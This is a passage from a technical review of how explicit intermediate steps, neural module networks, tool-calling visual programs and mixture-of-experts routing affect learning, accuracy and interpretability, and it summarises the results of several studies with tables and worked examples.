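So hiding the steps can't make the number of examples needed grow exponentially with the number of steps. This limit applies only when the step-supervised learner must meet a stricter accuracy target than the other learner, here 24 times stricter. If both must reach the same accuracy, Doron-Arad and colleagues can construct tasks where the gap in examples needed is arbitrarily large, though these are worst cases designed around one particular accuracy.

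The proof shows why this limit is compatible with the exponential gap for parity. Suppose a learner could succeed with $n$ examples if it saw the steps. Without them, it can try every possible way of filling in the steps, train once on each version, and use additional final answers to combine the resulting predictors into one that is nearly as good as the best. One version contains the true steps, so at least one predictor is likely to be good. The additional data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of versions, so it stays manageable. But the computation is infeasible, since 10 examples of 10 steps each already give $2^{100}$ versions to train on.

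Doron-Arad and colleagues find gaps in both the number of examples and the computation needed to learn one simple family of rules, where the probability of the next bit depends on a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits. For chains of $d^2$ steps, learning from final answers takes roughly $d$ times as many examples as learning from full chains. The computational gap is much larger, because learning is possible in polynomial time from full chains but not from final answers alone, assuming that parity is hard to learn when a fixed share of the answers are wrong. This assumption is common in cryptography, because solving equations no longer works once some of them are false.

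Joshi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for rules with a threshold. They think the main advantage of seeing the steps is that it saves computation.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a gap in the number of examples, but it doesn't contradict the new limit either. Their modular system benefits from an assumption about independent failures that they don't make for the end-to-end system. The limit also contains a factor of $1/\epsilon$, so it would allow an enormous gap at the failure rates they consider.

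### When the answer is easier than the steps

The last digits of two long numbers are enough to determine whether their product is even. A model that must write out the whole multiplication therefore has to learn much more than one that only has to say whether the product is even.

In an extreme version from Doron-Arad and colleagues, the first step can follow any rule, however complicated, but every later step outputs 0. Anyone can predict the final symbol without training, while learning the first step may take arbitrarily many examples. Hanneke and colleagues describe a family of rules for which predicting the final answer takes no training data when the number of steps is even, but no amount of data is enough when it is odd, even with all the steps shown.

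If only the final answer counts, extra labels can never increase the number of examples needed, because a learner can ignore them. Learning can become harder when the model must also get the steps right, as in a concept bottleneck, where the concept values are supposed to be accurate as well as useful. If some of the named concepts are hard to predict and matter little for the answer, learning them takes data and capacity that an end-to-end model could do without.

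### Gains from the division itself

Step labels are one way to tell a model how a task divides. In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) study what a model gains from the right division without step labels. They start from the finding that an undivided network can need exponentially more training examples as the dimension of its input (the number of independent ways the input can vary) grows. They then consider tasks whose answer is a sum of parts, each depending on only a few combinations of the input values. They derive that, for a network whose modules have the same form as these parts, the number of examples needed doesn't grow with the dimension of the whole input.

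The derivation treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights, which real networks only approximate. It also assumes that the task is a sum of parts, each with a small input. Even if these assumptions hold, some growth seems hard to avoid, because each module must find the right combinations of input values, and a larger input has more combinations to search.

In experiments on a task made of sums of sine waves, an ordinary modular network did worse than an undivided one. Boopathy and colleagues therefore added a step before normal training that adjusts which combination of inputs each module receives. The step looks for the combinations that let the network fit the data with the smallest possible weights, because a module that receives the wrong combination should need large ones. With this step, the modular network needed fewer examples than either alternative, and its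 modules ended up receiving nearly the same combinations that had generated the data.

The method also helped when the network had to classify every photograph in an input made by joining several small ones. The network could handle combinations of classes not seen in training. On a harder version of the sine task, the average test loss was 1.30 for the undivided network, 0.56 for the ordinary modular one and 0.39 with the new method. But the number of examples needed still grew with the input dimension, which Boopathy and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training modular networks.

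All of these tasks have the structure that the method searches for, so the results don't show how often it would help on ordinary data. The modules also pass on unnamed numbers, so readable states did not cause the gain.

### Paying for the labels

Labelling every state in a sequence of length $T$ takes $T$ labels, but a learner can sometimes avoid most of this work by choosing which states to ask about. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for tasks in which a fixed rule updates a state after each new input, such as keeping a running total modulo 7. The method learns short stretches, joins them into longer ones and asks for labels where they are needed. The total number of labels grows more slowly than any power of $T$.

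This works because the current state contains everything about the past that matters, so a solution for 10 steps also works in the middle of a sequence of 1,000. Many real tasks lack this property. For example, a doctor's next judgement may depend on any earlier detail of the case.

The labelled steps may also be the wrong ones. In the eight-bit example, where positions 1, 3, 6 and 8 matter, the designer might choose the parities of neighbouring pairs (1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, 7 and 8) as steps. Each pair contains one bit that matters and one that doesn't, so even a model that learns all four steps perfectly gets no information about the answer from them. If the steps are a strict bottleneck, the model's accuracy stays at 50%. If the model can also use the original bits, it faces the same hard problem as before and has to learn the steps as well.

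### Errors along the chain

A chain of steps can also lose accuracy at each step. If three independent steps are each right 95% of the time and the answer needs all of them, it will be right $0.95^3\approx86\%$ of the time. With 20 such steps, it will be right about 36% of the time.

Wies and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't assume errors in different steps are independent. The error in the final answer is at most the sum of the errors in the steps, each measured with correct earlier results as input. If three steps are each 95% accurate, the final answer is at least 85% accurate. Accuracy can be as high as 95% if the mistakes all fall on the same inputs, such as the most difficult ones. For 32-bit parity, the chain has 15 steps including the answer, so an average error of about 0.3% per step guarantees 95% accuracy in the final answer.

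How much damage an error does depends on the task. In a parity chain, two wrong steps cancel out. If each of the 15 steps independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, all of them are right only 46% of the time, but the final answer is right about 60% of the time. In the driving example, an accident requires every safeguard to fail, so adding a backup makes the system more reliable, whereas adding a step that must succeed would make it less reliable.

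If a person checks and corrects the first of the three steps, expected accuracy rises from 86% to 90%. An end-to-end model can't be corrected this way, but it also doesn't have to get three separate predictions right. To find out which design is better, researchers therefore have to measure both rather than just multiply step accuracies.

### Whether more computation makes the steps unnecessary

The most influential argument against building in such structure is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton describes how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their own understanding of the problem into their systems. This helped at first, but progress levelled off, and general methods that could use more computation eventually overtook these systems. He concludes that researchers should rely on search and learning,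 which continue to improve as computers get faster. The early attribute-based image classifiers fit this pattern, since end-to-end networks soon outperformed them.

Parity is a case where more computation doesn't replace human knowledge, if the training method stays the same. The number of possible sets of bits nearly doubles with each additional bit, so if training time grows at that rate, a thousand times more computing power handles only about ten more bits. Solving equations is fast, but it relies on a person knowing that the answer is a parity.

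However, parity is unusual because a partly correct solution predicts no better than chance. A classifier that has learned to recognise only the colour of a bird's wings can guess its species better than chance, and training can build on that. The hardness proofs concern the hardest tasks in a family and don't show that recognising birds or reading X-rays is among them. On tasks with many partial clues, Sutton's history is probably a better guide than these proofs, and the advantage of hand-labelled steps is likely to shrink as data and computation grow.

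Sutton's argument is also aimed at steps that people design, but a system can find useful steps by itself. Rajaraman and colleagues analyse a method that starts with a model that can solve short problems some of the time and a checker that tests whether a proposed final state is correct. The model learns to handle long sequences by solving short stretches and joining them, without anyone labelling the steps. This is close to what Sutton recommends, since the method turns computation into training data. In Rajaraman and colleagues' setting, the joined states keep a fixed meaning because the task defines them. In a task without such states, a checker that tests only the answer would reward any intermediate state that leads to a correct one, even if a person would misread that state.

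## Networks assembled from modules with named operations

Designers may know the steps of a task even when they can't label every one. Neural module networks use that knowledge to answer questions, usually about images. They have a small library of modules with names such as `find` and `count`, which they connect in a different arrangement, called a layout, for each question.

### From a question to an answer

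*Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) gives the example question "How many other things are there of the same size as the matte ball?" A recurrent network reads the question and outputs the layout `count(relocate(find))`. It also sets how much weight each module gives to each word, so `find` receives "matte ball" and `relocate` receives "size".

Meanwhile, a pretrained image network turns the picture into a grid of 15 by 10 cells, with a list of features for each cell. The modules then run from the inside of the layout outwards:

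1. `find` combines each cell's features with the words "matte ball" and outputs an attention map, which has one number per cell. The numbers should be high where the ball is.
2. `relocate` uses this map to collect the features of the ball, combines them with the word "size" and the features of every cell, and outputs a second map. This one should be high on the other objects of the same size.
3. `count` receives only the second map. It multiplies the map's values by learned weights to get a score for each possible answer, and the highest score wins.

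On one of Hu and colleagues' test images, the first map highlights a green matte ball, the second highlights the other objects of the same size, and the network's answer, 4, is correct. A person can check each map by laying it over the picture.

Some of the other modules are fixed formulas, such as `and`, which takes the smaller of two maps' values in each cell, and `or`, which takes the larger. But most modules have learned weights, and their names describe only what the designers hoped they would do. Hu and colleagues note that they didn't restrict the modules' behaviour during training.

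### Early results, with and without labelled layouts

The first module networks used hand-written rules to turn a sentence's grammatical structure into a layout. In *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016) instead used a grammatical parser to produce a few candidate layouts and trained a small network to pick one. The model tried a layout, and the better that layout predicted the correct answer, the more likely training made the network to choose it again. This method didn't require anyone to label the right layout.

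On VQA, a set of more than 200,000 images with questions written by people, this model was right 59.4% of the time, compared with 58.9% for a conventional attention network and 58.7% for the earlier module network. On 263 questions about US geography, it reached 54.3%, compared with 51% for a system that translated questions into logic. Its clearest gain came on a version of the geography questions that distinguished "What cities are in Texas?" from "Are there any cities in Texas?", where choosing the layout raised accuracy from 35.7% to 42.9%.

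The last layer of the VQA model received the question directly, as well as the modules' result, so it could rely on general knowledge, such as that most bears are brown, instead of the image.

Hu and colleagues dropped the parser and let a network output any layout. They tested the network on CLEVR, a dataset of about 850,000 questions about computer-generated scenes of simple solids. Each question comes with the program that generated it, and the researchers converted these programs into expert layouts.

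| Model | Layouts supplied in training | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention network without modules | none | 68.5% |
| Earlier module network | expert | 72.1% |
| Hu and colleagues, from scratch | none | 69.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, imitating the expert | expert | 78.9% |
| The same, then searching for better layouts | expert at first | 83.7% |

The modules gave almost no advantage without expert layouts. On questions that compare two objects' size, colour, material or shape, the model trained from scratch was right about half the time, no better than guessing yes or no. The fully trained version scored between 83% and 93% on the same questions.

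On real photographs, module networks had almost no advantage, even when training started from expert layouts. Hu and colleagues' module network scored 64.9% on VQA, compared with 64.7% for the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge using the same image features. Networks designed for visual reasoning but not divided into modules soon matched module networks in many cases.

### New combinations of familiar words

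People who know the words "violin", "under" and "car" can answer "Is there a violin under the car?" even if they have never seen the question. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, tested whether networks can do the same. Their images contain five randomly placed letters and digits, and the questions have the form "Is there an A left of a B?", with 36 characters and four relations. In the hardest version, training pairs each first character with only one second character. The network learns from 144 different questions and is then tested on the other 4,896.

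The module networks in this test each had three modules with the same internal design and differed only in how the modules were connected. In the tree layout, one module received the image and the first character, another received the image and the second character, and the third combined their outputs using the relation. In the chain layout, the image passed through the modules one after another.

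The tree made almost no errors on the hardest version, while two undivided networks, MAC and FiLM, had error rates of 13.7% and 34.7%. The chain did worse than both, barely better than chance. When training included every pair of characters, however, the chain learned the task with little difficulty, and MAC and FiLM had error rates below 1%. An ordinary test would therefore not have revealed that the chain was a bad layout.

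Bahdanau and colleagues then let training choose between the tree and the chain. The outcome depended mostly on the starting point:

| Initial probability of the tree | Error, first module design | Error, second module design |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.9% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The researchers note that even 10% would be a lucky start on a realistic task, where the number of possible layouts grows exponentially. In another experiment, they fixed the tree but had the model learn which words to give each module. The average error was 27.2% when each character had one partner in training and 2.8% when it had two. Nine of the ten runs with two partners were almost perfect. Slightly more varied data may therefore make up for some missing design knowledge.

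*How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) repeated the test with only two characters per image, which makes the training data more biased. In this test, networks with a separate module for each sub-task generalised significantly better than networks that used one module for all sub-tasks.

These experiments support matching the connections to the task, but they provide little evidence about readable states, because the three modules had no named operations and passed each other ordinary features that a person can't interpret.

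### Checking the modules against their names

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether modules with names do what the names say. One of their datasets, NLVR2, asks whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs. The sentence "All the dogs are black" becomes

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

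An object detector first proposes boxes around objects in the photographs, and each module gives every box a probability. `find[dogs]` should give high probabilities to all the dogs, and `filter[black]` should keep only the black ones. In one example, a basic module network answered correctly, but its `find` module missed a dog because it was already doing part of the filtering.

Hu and colleagues had noticed something similar in a `find` module that was supposed to locate a "metallic red thing" but also used the word "right" from the question. Because the next module would search to the right of the object, `find` concentrated on the left half of the image. They presented this as a strength, but it could hide a red object on the right from a person checking the map.

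To measure how common such behaviour is, Subramanian and colleagues had experts draw the correct boxes for each module in 536 examples. The researchers supplied the correct layouts so that parsing errors could not affect the result. A module's score is its F1, the harmonic mean of the share of its selected boxes that were correct and the share of the correct boxes that it selected. The highest possible average was 0.89 because the detector didn't always propose a suitable box.

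| Model on NLVR2 | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided network (LXMERT) | 71.7% | |
| Modules, flexible `count` | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules, `count` adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Modules, restricted `count` | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Restricted `count`, isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Restricted `count`, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Restricted `count`, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

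The module network in the second row almost matched the undivided one, but its intermediate states were mostly wrong. Its `count` module received the image features along with the probabilities, so it could find and filter objects itself. In one case, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, but `count` still produced the right number.

The simplest remedy is a `count` that adds up the probabilities it receives. This forces the earlier modules to provide good probabilities, but it counts a dog twice if two boxes overlap on it, and it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. The restricted version has no access to the image features and uses fewer than 300 weights to discount overlapping and improbable boxes.

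In a modern language network, the vector for "car" in "red car" also carries information about "red", so `find[car]` may find only red cars. To address this, Subramanian and colleagues blanked out the words a module wasn't supposed to use. Before this change, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in one picture, apparently because the sentence mentioned eating and these llamas weren't eating. Afterwards, it selected the right boxes.

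Pretraining gave `find` and `filter` direct practice on another dataset in which the objects were already labelled. It improved faithfulness without lowering accuracy.

All the changes together raised the faithfulness score from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. A score of 0.47 is still only a little over half of what was possible, and scores differed widely, with 0.71 for `find[dogs]` and 0.05 for safety pins. The score for `relocate`, which often has to pick out small things such as tongues and spots, fell from 0.27 to 0.21.

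The second dataset, DROP, asks questions about paragraphs of text, many of which require counting or arithmetic. Each module spreads probability over the words of the passage, and the researchers marked the correct passages for 215 questions. They scored a module by its cross-entropy:

$$-\sum_{i}\log(\text{probability placed on correct passage } i)$$

Lower scores are better. With two correct passages, the best possible score is about 1.4, and a score of 6.5 would mean that each correct passage received roughly 4% of the probability.

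| Model on DROP | Answer score (F1) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Some layouts labelled | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Some layouts and module outputs labelled | 65.7 | 6.5 |
| No layouts labelled, with a shortcut module | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No layouts labelled, no shortcut module | 60.8 | 6.9 |

The output labels came from simple rules and covered only the modules that find numbers and dates, yet `find` improved as well. Removing the shortcut module, which predicts an answer directly from the text, made the other modules more faithful but lowered the answer score by 2.7 points. As in Koh and colleagues' bird experiments, extra labels didn't reduce accuracy, but removing a path to the answer did.

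If the library lacks an operation, another module may also have to perform it. Without a module that picks the largest number, `find[touchdown]` has to find only the longest touchdown instead of all of them. Removing the sorting and comparison modules gave a cross-entropy of 8.4, worse than the 6.5 of the model with labelled outputs.

More faithful modules didn't reliably generalise better. Subramanian and colleagues tested three NLVR2 models on longer layouts and new combinations of modules, and the least faithful one tended to do best. On DROP, they trained models on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested them on minimums and "less than". Labelling module outputs raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. The results may differ because the DROP labels taught the modules exactly the skill that the new questions reused.

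### Programs that call ready-made tools

Later systems avoid training the modules together. In VisProg (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022, *Visual Programming*), a language model receives a question and a few example questions with matching programs. It then writes a new program without access to the image. An interpreter runs the program line by line, calling existing vision models where necessary. To decide whether a small truck is to the left or right of people wearing helmets, the program locates the people, crops the area to one side of them and checks it for a small truck.

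On a subset of GQA, a set of multi-step questions about photographs, VisProg reached 50.5% by running five programs and taking the majority answer. The question-answering model it calls as a tool scored 47.8% on its own. On NLVR2, VisProg reached 62.4% without training on pairs of images, well below the 76.3% of a similar model trained for the task.

When people used the readable steps to reword their instructions, the score for tagging objects rose from 63.7 to 75.7. For example, asking for the "most recent CEO of IBM" worked better than asking for the "CEO of IBM".

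*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) has a language model write ordinary Python. To answer how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair, the program finds eight muffins and two children and divides. ViperGPT scored 48.1% on GQA, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2, which it uses as a tool, and up to 72.1% for models trained on the task.

Surís and colleagues say that their design guarantees faithfulness "by construction". This is true of the division, because Python's division operation is fixed and can't change through training. The vision tools are also trained separately, so training can't shift work from one to another. But a tool can still give a wrong answer, and a program can pass most of a question to a tool that accepts any question.

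It is also unclear how much the programs contribute. Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, found that ViperGPT's advantage over BLIP-2 came from choosing different tools for each benchmark and disappeared with a more general set of tools. ViperGPT also kept much of its performance when they removed BLIP-2, and when they removed every tool except BLIP-2.

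### Programs compared with single multimodal models

In *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested InternVL1.5-2B alone and as a tool inside VisProg. InternVL1.5-2B is a small model that answers questions about images.

| | GQA, no extra training | GQA, after training on GQA | Open Images, after training on GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
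| Model alone | 63.2% | 64.6% | 42.7% |
| Model inside VisProg | 56.3% | 58.0% | 44.7% |

Training a program's tools from final answers is difficult because each step normally keeps only its most probable result, which blocks the training signal. Wan and colleagues keep all the probabilities instead. If the detector proposes several boxes for a laptop, the probability that the laptop is plastic becomes

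$$P(\text{yes})=\sum_k P(\text{yes}\mid\text{box }k)\,P(\text{box }k)$$

Suppose this gives 0.3 for the laptop and 0.2 for a chair. The probability that at least one is plastic is $1-0.7\times0.8=0.44$. If the correct answer was "yes", training can adjust both tools.

The single model led by more than six points on the familiar task, but the program led by two points on Open Images, which has a different set of questions. Wan and colleagues suggest that a question about a cropped person's clothes looks much the same in both datasets, even if the full photographs and questions differ. Part of the gain needed no special training, since the conventionally trained model already scored 43.5% inside VisProg. A two-point lead on one dataset is weak evidence for a general advantage on unfamiliar tasks, and unlike Bahdanau and colleagues' test, this one doesn't isolate new combinations of known words.

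When Wan and colleagues switched VisProg to a newer detector and a newer question-answering model, its starting accuracy on GQA was also practically unchanged, at 56.2%, although Surís and colleagues had argued that improving any module would directly improve the whole system. The programs were rarely at fault when a 2024 language model wrote them, and most errors came from the vision tools. In Gupta and Kembhavi's earlier analysis, wrong programs had been the main source of errors on GQA.

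Training from final answers could also bring back the problem that Subramanian and colleagues found, because it doesn't require a tool's intermediate answers to be correct. When Wan and colleagues corrupted half of the training programs, for example by replacing a module's inputs at random, training still improved another vision model's GQA score by 2.6 points, compared with 3.7 points with intact programs. Much of the improvement therefore didn't depend on training each tool on its assigned step.

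Single models still have trouble with long chains of conditions, which programs seem well suited to handle. On *MM-CondChain* (2026), a benchmark with conditions such as "if a permission dialog appears and the interface is green, click Allow", the best multimodal model scored 53.33 out of 100 in March 2026, and scores fell sharply as the chains got longer. These results don't show that a program-writing system would do better.

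The evidence on cost is indirect. A program needs a call to a language model and then one or more calls to vision tools, while a single model can answer in one call, so it is probably cheaper to run unless it writes out long reasoning first. Gupta and Kembhavi tested only part of GQA to limit what they spent on generating programs. A single program with hand-picked examples scored 50.0%, and their majority vote took five times as much computation. Programs save money mainly when a new task would otherwise require collecting data and training a model.

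The two approaches have also begun to merge. *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* (2026) describes newer systems in which a multimodal model writes its own Python tools for each question instead of depending on a fixed library. Such code is harder to check against a picture because variables and loops may hide the coordinates.

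## Dividing a network into experts

The designers of a module network give each module a name and a job. In a mixture of experts, training determines which inputs each expert handles. With $N$ experts $f_1,\dots,f_N$, the output for input $x$ is a weighted sum of their results:

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(x)\,f_i(x),\qquad g_i(x)=\frac{e^{s_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j(x)}}$$

The router computes a score $s_i(x)$ for each expert and converts the scores into the weights $g_i(x)$, which are positive and add up to 1.

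In this form, every expert runs on every input. To save computation, most large models keep only the highest few scores and set the other weights to zero. Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the model keeps the top two. Their weights become 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two experts don't run.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer usually has its own router and set of experts. Command A+, a model from Cohere, has 128 experts. The router selects eight for each token, and one more always runs. The model has 218 billion weights but uses only about 25 billion per token, so it needs roughly a ninth of the computation of an undivided model of the same size. It still needs enough memory for all 218 billion weights.

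The router's choices are easy to record, but a record such as "experts 30 and 86" is only informative if a person can describe what those experts do.

### When some experts get no work

Module collapse can begin when one expert does slightly better than the others by chance early in training. The router sends it more inputs, the extra training improves it, and the router then sends it even more. The other experts learn little and may end up unused.

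Developers usually discourage uneven use of experts with a load-balancing penalty. If $F_i$ is the share of tokens sent to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average weight the router gives it, a common penalty is $N\sum_i F_iP_i$, where $N$ is the number of experts. With four experts, this equals 1 when all are used equally and 4 when one expert gets every token and all the weight. Developers also add random noise to the router's scores, so that rarely used experts also get trained, or limit how many tokens each expert can accept.

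These methods keep the experts busy without giving them distinct roles. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, measure the two properties separately on tasks with $R$ equally common rules and the same number of modules. If $p(m)$ is the share of the work that goes to module $m$, and $I(m;r)$ is how much the choice of module reveals about the rule, two of their scores are

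$$\text{collapse}=1-R\min_m p(m),\qquad \text{lack of specialisation}=1-\frac{I(m;r)}{\log R}$$

Both are best at 0. With four rules and four modules, they work out as follows:

| Routing | Collapse | Lack of specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| One module per rule | 0 | 0 |
| One module idle, another handling two rules | 1 | 0.25 |
| Random | 0 | 1 |

Random routing gets a perfect collapse score, and a load-balancing penalty would have no objection to it.

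### Good divisions that training doesn't find

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on artificial tasks to find out whether specialisation helps and whether training produces it. In the simplest task, the input is two numbers and a label $c$ that says which rule applies. Each rule combines the numbers differently:

$$y=\alpha_c x_1+\beta_c x_2$$

Other tasks used sequences, with a rule chosen separately at each position. The number of rules ranged from 2 to 32, and the researchers compared four kinds of model:

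| Model | What determines each module's weight |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | there is only one large module |
| Learned modular | training, using the numbers and the rule label |
| Learned modular, label only | training, using only the rule label |
| Perfectly specialised | the researchers assign one module to each rule |

The perfectly specialised model performed best in most comparisons. It also learned faster and kept its advantage on inputs unlike the training data, such as longer sequences. The learned modular model usually outperformed the monolithic one, but often only slightly.

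The monolithic model did about as well as the others, and sometimes better, when there were only a few rules. Perfect specialisation had a clear advantage when there were many, but the learned models also had the most trouble then. As the number of rules grew, more modules went unused and the rest overlapped more. Giving the router only the rule label helped just slightly, even though the label contained all the information it needed.

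The learned models could have represented the perfect division, so the failure came from training. Glasmachers' stacked modules failed in a similar way. However, Mittal and colleagues didn't tune the training settings for each model, and they suggest load balancing as a possible remedy but didn't test it. Their models also had unlimited data, so the study doesn't show whether specialisation reduces the number of examples needed. Boopathy and colleagues found that it did on other artificial tasks.

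### Looking for roles in a large model

Nobody knows the true rules behind ordinary text, so a similar test on a language model has to start with a guess about what its experts do. In June 2026, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria published such a test of Command A+ in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* They first recorded which experts the router favoured for six kinds of material: mathematics, code, general questions, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. For each kind, they selected the 16 experts whose use rose most above its normal level.

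Before removing any experts, the researchers wrote down a prediction for each of these families. Removing a family should hurt performance on its own kind of material more than removing 16 random experts would, and should hurt performance on any other kind at most a third as much. They removed experts by preventing the router from selecting them, so other experts processed their tokens.

The main test measured how much worse the model became at predicting text, in nats per token. An increase of 1 nat means the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls, on average, to about 37% of what it was. The test compared languages only with other languages and skills only with other skills.

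| Family removed | Damage to its own material | Threshold from random removals | Worst damage elsewhere | Passes on best estimates | Passes allowing for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | yes | yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | yes, barely | no |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | no | no |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | yes | no |
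| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | no, barely | no |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | | no | no |

Only the Arabic family passed both versions of the test. Results for the other families depended on the measurement. The Spanish family looked separate on one collection of texts, but on Wikipedia articles, removing it also damaged Arabic. The mathematics family looked separate when the researchers measured how well the model predicted written solutions. When the model had to solve problems, removing the mathematics family lowered accuracy by 16 points in mathematics, tested on only 25 questions, and by 11 points on general questions, of which there were only 80. Removing the code family made the model much worse at predicting the text of programming problems but had no measurable effect on solving them.

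Salomone and colleagues conclude that apparent modularity in this model "mostly dissolves" under careful testing. When they repeated the test with the model's weights at higher numerical precision, again only Arabic passed both versions. How often the router used an expert was also a weak indicator of its importance. Removing up to 32 of the experts shared by all kinds of material lowered accuracy on general questions by only about 11 points.

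This conclusion may be somewhat too strong. For five of the six families, removing the family hurt performance on its own material more than random removals did, so the experts specialise to some degree, even if most don't form separate modules. Each family also appears to be a set of 16 expert numbers that were switched off in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection to expert 30 in the next, so each family may have included many unrelated experts.

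*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) does report a difference between layers in another model. Switching off the experts used by only one language lowered accuracy on mathematics problems in that language if the experts were in early or late layers, but made almost no difference in the middle layers. Removing them from early layers impaired the model's understanding of the question, while removing them from late layers made it less consistent about answering in the right language.

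### A claim that modules emerge on their own

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied six undivided language models with 24 to 123 billion weights, using 46 tasks that cover language and formal, physical and social reasoning. These four abilities depend on different networks in the human brain.

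Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron $i$, meaning a single hidden value in certain layers, the researchers calculated

$$a_i=\big(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}}\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's value on each version of the problem, and the derivative estimates how much the model's preference for the correct answer depends on that value. A neuron scores highly if its value differs between the versions and affects the answer.

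The researchers then took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. These neurons overlapped by 12.9% on average for two tasks from the same domain, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Next, they replaced the values of one task's top neurons with those from the alternative problem and tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks from the same domain and 2.5% on tasks from different domains. Language neurons were the most specific. Changing their values reduced accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks from other domains.

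Tasks from the same domain also share vocabulary, which could produce some of the overlap. To check this, Han and colleagues examined GPT-2, an older model that can't do the reasoning tasks. It separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. That makes shared vocabulary a less likely explanation, though GPT-2 differs from the newer models in many other ways. The assignment of tasks to brain networks is also partly a hypothesis, because many of these tasks haven't been tested on people in a brain scanner.

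### Why the two results can both be right

| | Salomone and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parts removed or altered | 16 of 128 experts | 0.1% of neurons |
| How they were chosen | how much the router favours them | estimated effect on the answer |
| Main measure | text prediction | task accuracy |
| Compared with | other languages, or other skills | other cognitive domains |
| Test of separation | worst side effect | average side effect |

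The choice of comparison groups matters most. Salomone and colleagues found that removing the code experts also damaged mathematics, and counted this as evidence against modularity. But the result fits Han and colleagues' claim well, because they treat mathematics and code as one domain, formal reasoning. Similarly, the Command A+ study tests whether Spanish is separate from Arabic, while the other study tests whether language is separate from reasoning.

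An average can also hide a large side effect on one task. Han and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on the answer, so their sets leave out most neurons that merely happen to be active on the same text, whereas a set of 16 experts includes many of them.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied neurons inside the experts of six models. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the router's weight, and selected the top 6.25% for each kind of text, such as medicine or code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%.

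The neurons important for one kind of text were spread across experts that also contained neurons important for other kinds. Some experts had a disproportionate share of these neurons, and the router tended to favour them for that kind of text, with median correlations between 0.37 and 0.67. This would explain why removing an expert that looks like a mathematics expert in the router's records also damages other skills.

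The sets of neurons depend on format as well as subject. When the subject stayed the same but the format changed from multiple-choice questions to written answers, the overlap averaged only 35%, compared with 61–67% for samples in the same format. A set of neurons that appears to be for medicine may therefore be partly for answering multiple-choice questions.

### Experts named after brain networks

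Developers can also assign roles to experts. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) made four copies of every layer in a trained language model and named them Language, Logic, Social and World, after networks in the human brain. In each layer, a router sends each token to one of the four copies.

The training has three stages:

1. The experts train on 3,055 worked answers to reasoning questions. A language model has labelled every sentence with one of the four names, and each token trains only the expert with that label.
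2. The experts stay fixed while the router learns to choose between them on the same data.
3. The whole model trains end to end on 939,000 ordinary examples with no role labels.

The experts largely kept their roles through the third stage, although nothing in that stage required it. Removing the Logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on mathematics problems, while removing the Social expert slightly improved it. The router's use of the Social expert also correlated at 0.7 with people's ratings of how much a sentence was about someone's mental state. Because those ratings came from an earlier study, this correlation is better evidence than the router's agreement with labels from language models.

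The experts' names didn't always match their behavior. A test that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language network picked out the Language expert in early layers but the World expert in later ones. A similar test for social reasoning was worse at finding the Social expert, perhaps because it used only ten pairs of examples. Removing the Language expert reduced performance on every skill tested.

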